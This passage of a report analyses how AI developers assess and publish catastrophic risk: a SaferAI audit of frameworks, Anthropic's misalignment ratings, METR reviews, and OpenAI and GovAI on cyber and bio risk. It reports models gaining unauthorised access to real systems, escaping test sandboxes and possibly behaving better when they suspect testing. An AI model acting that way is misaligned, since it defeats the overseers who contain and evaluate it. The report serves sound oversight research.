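| A new version or tool lets the model solve task D | The limit then requires safeguards to stop at least 77% |
| Someone steals the model | Safeguards on the hosted version no longer protect against the stolen copy |
| Repairing a serious fault takes longer than the assessment assumed | The average protection over the year is lower than the estimate |

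Without numbers, a company can always describe the latest bad result as not quite serious enough. Some of these events will happen when the company is least inclined to notice them, such as just after a successful launch. The chief risk officer's team should therefore watch for them, and the board committee should hear about any that occur.

If a decision to proceed relied on the exemptions for a "similarly safe or safer model" and the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Separately, the developer must review its whole Framework at least once a year after release. The review covers any failures to follow the Framework and whether it will still be adequate for the models the developer expects to have over the next 12 months.

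The AI Office can also reopen the decision to proceed, since it can request corrective measures, as Martino Lena notes. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

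## What developers' published assessments contain

The AI Office receives a signatory's full Model Report, but other readers depend on what the company chooses to publish. A company publishes a safety framework to explain how it intends to assess and limit risk. It reports what it found in system cards, which accompany new models, and in periodic risk reports. These documents contain much more about what models can do than about how likely harm is.

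### An audit of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and divides responsibility for them, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its framework meets the highest standard. One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

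Total scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their rivals, but they would still miss nearly half of the marks.

| What the audit looked for | Highest mark | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Meta, 41% | xAI 31%, the rest 4–29% |
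| Priority for the most severe and probable risks | Cohere, 75% | As low as 0% |
| Risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, the rest below 10% |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | 10% | 0–10% |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 0–10% |

Meta and xAI did best on risk modelling because they published scenarios or pathways to harm. No company gave a probability or severity for its scenarios.

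The low marks for risk tolerance have a similar cause. xAI specifies a level of harm (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) and OpenAI specifies a higher one, but neither gives the probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable. A threshold of 100 deaths isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to that many. The company could turn it into a usable acceptance criterion by adding, for example, that the yearly probability must stay below one in 10,000.

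Cohere came last overall but first on prioritisation, because it describes how it assesses the likelihood and severity of harms and rates both in words.

The audit covers only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with good private practices scores badly if its framework leaves them out, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. For instance, they call NVIDIA's scoring scheme "sophisticated", although its formula omits the number of people a hazard would harm.

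The auditors also have their own views. They worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the audit. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Other assessors rank companies differently. The audit gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but the project AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also counted evidence outside the frameworks.

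Some of the scores are out of date because companies have since replaced the frameworks assessed. Anthropic replaced its May 2025 policy in February 2026, and NAVER has also replaced its framework. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, so scores for the new versions would show whether the companies had improved.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a useful example of an assessment that a company has carried out, rather than promised in a framework, because it can be read alongside the company's August Risk Report. In the first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic said the purpose was to evaluate catastrophic risk in light of both the models' capabilities and its safeguards.

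| Stage | What Anthropic published about Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Identify | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, with separate tests of hacking and influence operations |
| Gather evidence | Tests of the model, comparisons with earlier models, external tests, and internal measures of the pace of research |
| Estimate likelihood | "Low" for catastrophic harm from misalignment |
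| Compare with thresholds | Past the threshold for help with known weapons (CB-1), but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2) |
| Add safeguards | The same biological safeguards as earlier models, and a wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity |

Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic gives no probability or yearly frequency for any of these harms.

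The argument about biological weapons relies on capability thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the safeguards it was already using.

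Comparing a model with an earlier one is a sensible shortcut, but it can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new model added 10% to a risk, no single increase would look alarming, yet the risk would almost double after seven models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's next assessment, published in November. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above.

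The evidence he quotes from that assessment shows why this is hard to answer. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. On each task, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings were also estimated rather than measured against a control group working without the model.

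Manipulation gets less attention. Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. This comparison doesn't show whether the risk from any of the three models is acceptable.

A system card also covers only the models it accompanies. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic planned to use it only inside the company. Such a model can still add to the risk, for example by escaping from a test or speeding up the development of its successors, so it is important that the periodic Risk Report covers models without a system card.

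### What "low" and "very low" mean

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) reviewed the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, and concluded from this that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

| Assessment | Rating for misalignment | Main reason given |
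|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very low, not completely negligible | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Very low, but higher than before | Errors in safety work that a stronger model would make serious |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Very low | No more capable than Fable 5 and no new worrying tendencies |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Low | More uncertainty after incidents |
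| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Low | The August report |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Low | Company tests and monitoring, with outside testing |

When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview, it said the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". The label therefore covers a range of risks, and a reader can't tell how close a model is to the top of that range.

The label changed within weeks of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and that a fault in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online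 during an AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". So the company became less sure of its assessment, but did not conclude that Opus 5 was more dangerous than it had thought or that Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 5.

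Raising a rating because of greater uncertainty is good practice, since waiting for proof would leave in place a rating the company no longer fully trusted. But a one-word rating can't show whether the estimate rose or became less certain. Suppose a company's best estimate stays at 0.1% a year while its range widens from 0.05–0.2% to 0.01–1%. Publishing the range would show that only the uncertainty had grown, and that the upper end was now five times as high.

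It is also unclear what the change of label affects. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 at the new rating of "low", so that rating is evidently acceptable to the company. Readers could use the scale as an acceptance criterion only if they knew which rating would stop a release.

The latest evidence on misalignment is encouraging but ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, so the lower rate may reflect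 either improved behavior or a greater ability to recognize tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and research into the model's inner workings. A useful check would be to compare the escape rate in scenarios where the model voiced suspicion with the rate where it didn't. Similar rates would make suspicion a less likely explanation, although the model might be suspicious without saying so.

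According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", after disclosing an 11-month gap in its filters. A filter gives no protection while it is off, however well it performs in tests, so companies should report how much of their traffic each safeguard covers as well as how often it works.

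### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed how people used its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge such questions poorly.

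METR judged the August report more favourably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed well before the risk is high.

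Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. AI's contribution is therefore probably less than a doubling, as Anthropic concluded, but the call is close and the interval also allows for more.

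Zvi thinks METR's estimate leaves Anthropic no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. He has a point. A company that includes a safety margin would treat an estimate this close to the threshold as over it.

METR also collected staff members' own estimates, and those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. Individual productivity is different from the progress of models, and the size of the gap between them is a good reason not to use one as a proxy for the other.

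Outsiders can check only part of this work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient test result.

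### OpenAI's decisions on two models

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had placed Astra at the highest cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, so readers can link the restrictions to a published capability threshold. Astra's results on AISI's Zero Energy range support OpenAI's judgement of the model's skill, but AISI ran the test with the safeguards off, so the results provide no evidence about how well the restrictions work.

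OpenAI released a model that was already at the top of the cybersecurity scale, so that level alone can't explain why it treated GPT-6.1 Astra differently. To understand that decision, outsiders would need to know which tests counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, what the results were and what limit OpenAI applied. The same details would help them judge GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI also tested, because a problem in one version may persist in the next.

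### Comparing biological assessments across companies

Even detailed results may be impossible to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 19 October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. It attributes this partly to the discretion the current requirements allow.

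Hong and colleagues measured how much AI changed beginners' chances of success in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic reported working days saved and a feasibility score for Mythos 5.2. No formula converts one set of results into the other. A company's label, such as "CB-1", also has no fixed equivalent on another company's scale.

GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. A useful format would cover who took part, what help the comparison group had, which safeguards were on and how uncertain the result is. Developers could still run different tests, but readers would know when a comparison was unfair.

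GovAI also found that assessments concentrate on ordinary public release and are less consistent in covering trusted access, in which approved customers get a less restricted model. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available to organisations that pass a vetting process. The residual risk from Mythos depends heavily on the quality of that vetting and on whether anyone can steal an approved customer's account, and testing Fable's filters does not measure either factor.

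GovAI also prioritises publishing evaluations of the safeguards themselves. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed harmful requests. To tell which, readers need to know what share of harmful requests each version blocked.

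### Why companies withhold details

Some companies keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and the Opus 5.5 card states that the company's tests follow both this framework and its older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Having two documents lets a company keep its own method while addressing the Code's requirements, but a reader has to consult both to learn which rules governed a decision.

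The companies mostly cite weak evidence as their reason for avoiding risk estimates. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its misalignment thresholds are exploratory, so it does not attach acceptance criteria to them. Cohere leaves radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks out of its framework because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. Google DeepMind's caution is easier to defend because the company still tracks misalignment, while Cohere's reasoning would exclude a severe risk because nobody has studied it well.

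Anthropic says it also redacts its reports because some details could help people misuse a model and others are commercially sensitive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the company's progress would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

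These are good reasons for hiding research methods or attack techniques, but they don't apply to the definitions of the ratings. If Anthropic said that "low" means less than one chance in 1,000 a year, neither an attacker nor a rival would learn anything useful. The company may not trust its estimates enough to choose a number, which would be reasonable, but it could say so and give a wide range.

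Ziosi and colleagues sort such gaps into three kinds: those where scientists don't agree on a method, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies haven't applied widely accepted methods. Estimating the yearly probability of catastrophic misalignment is a problem of the first kind, so a regulator can't expect a precise answer soon. The marginal-risk clauses that SaferAI found in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks belong to the second, because the usual practice is to set limits on the risk itself.

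Other gaps are failures of implementation. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use model and system cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to write such a list, define its ratings, report how many harmful requests its safeguards stop, or state which result would have changed its decision.
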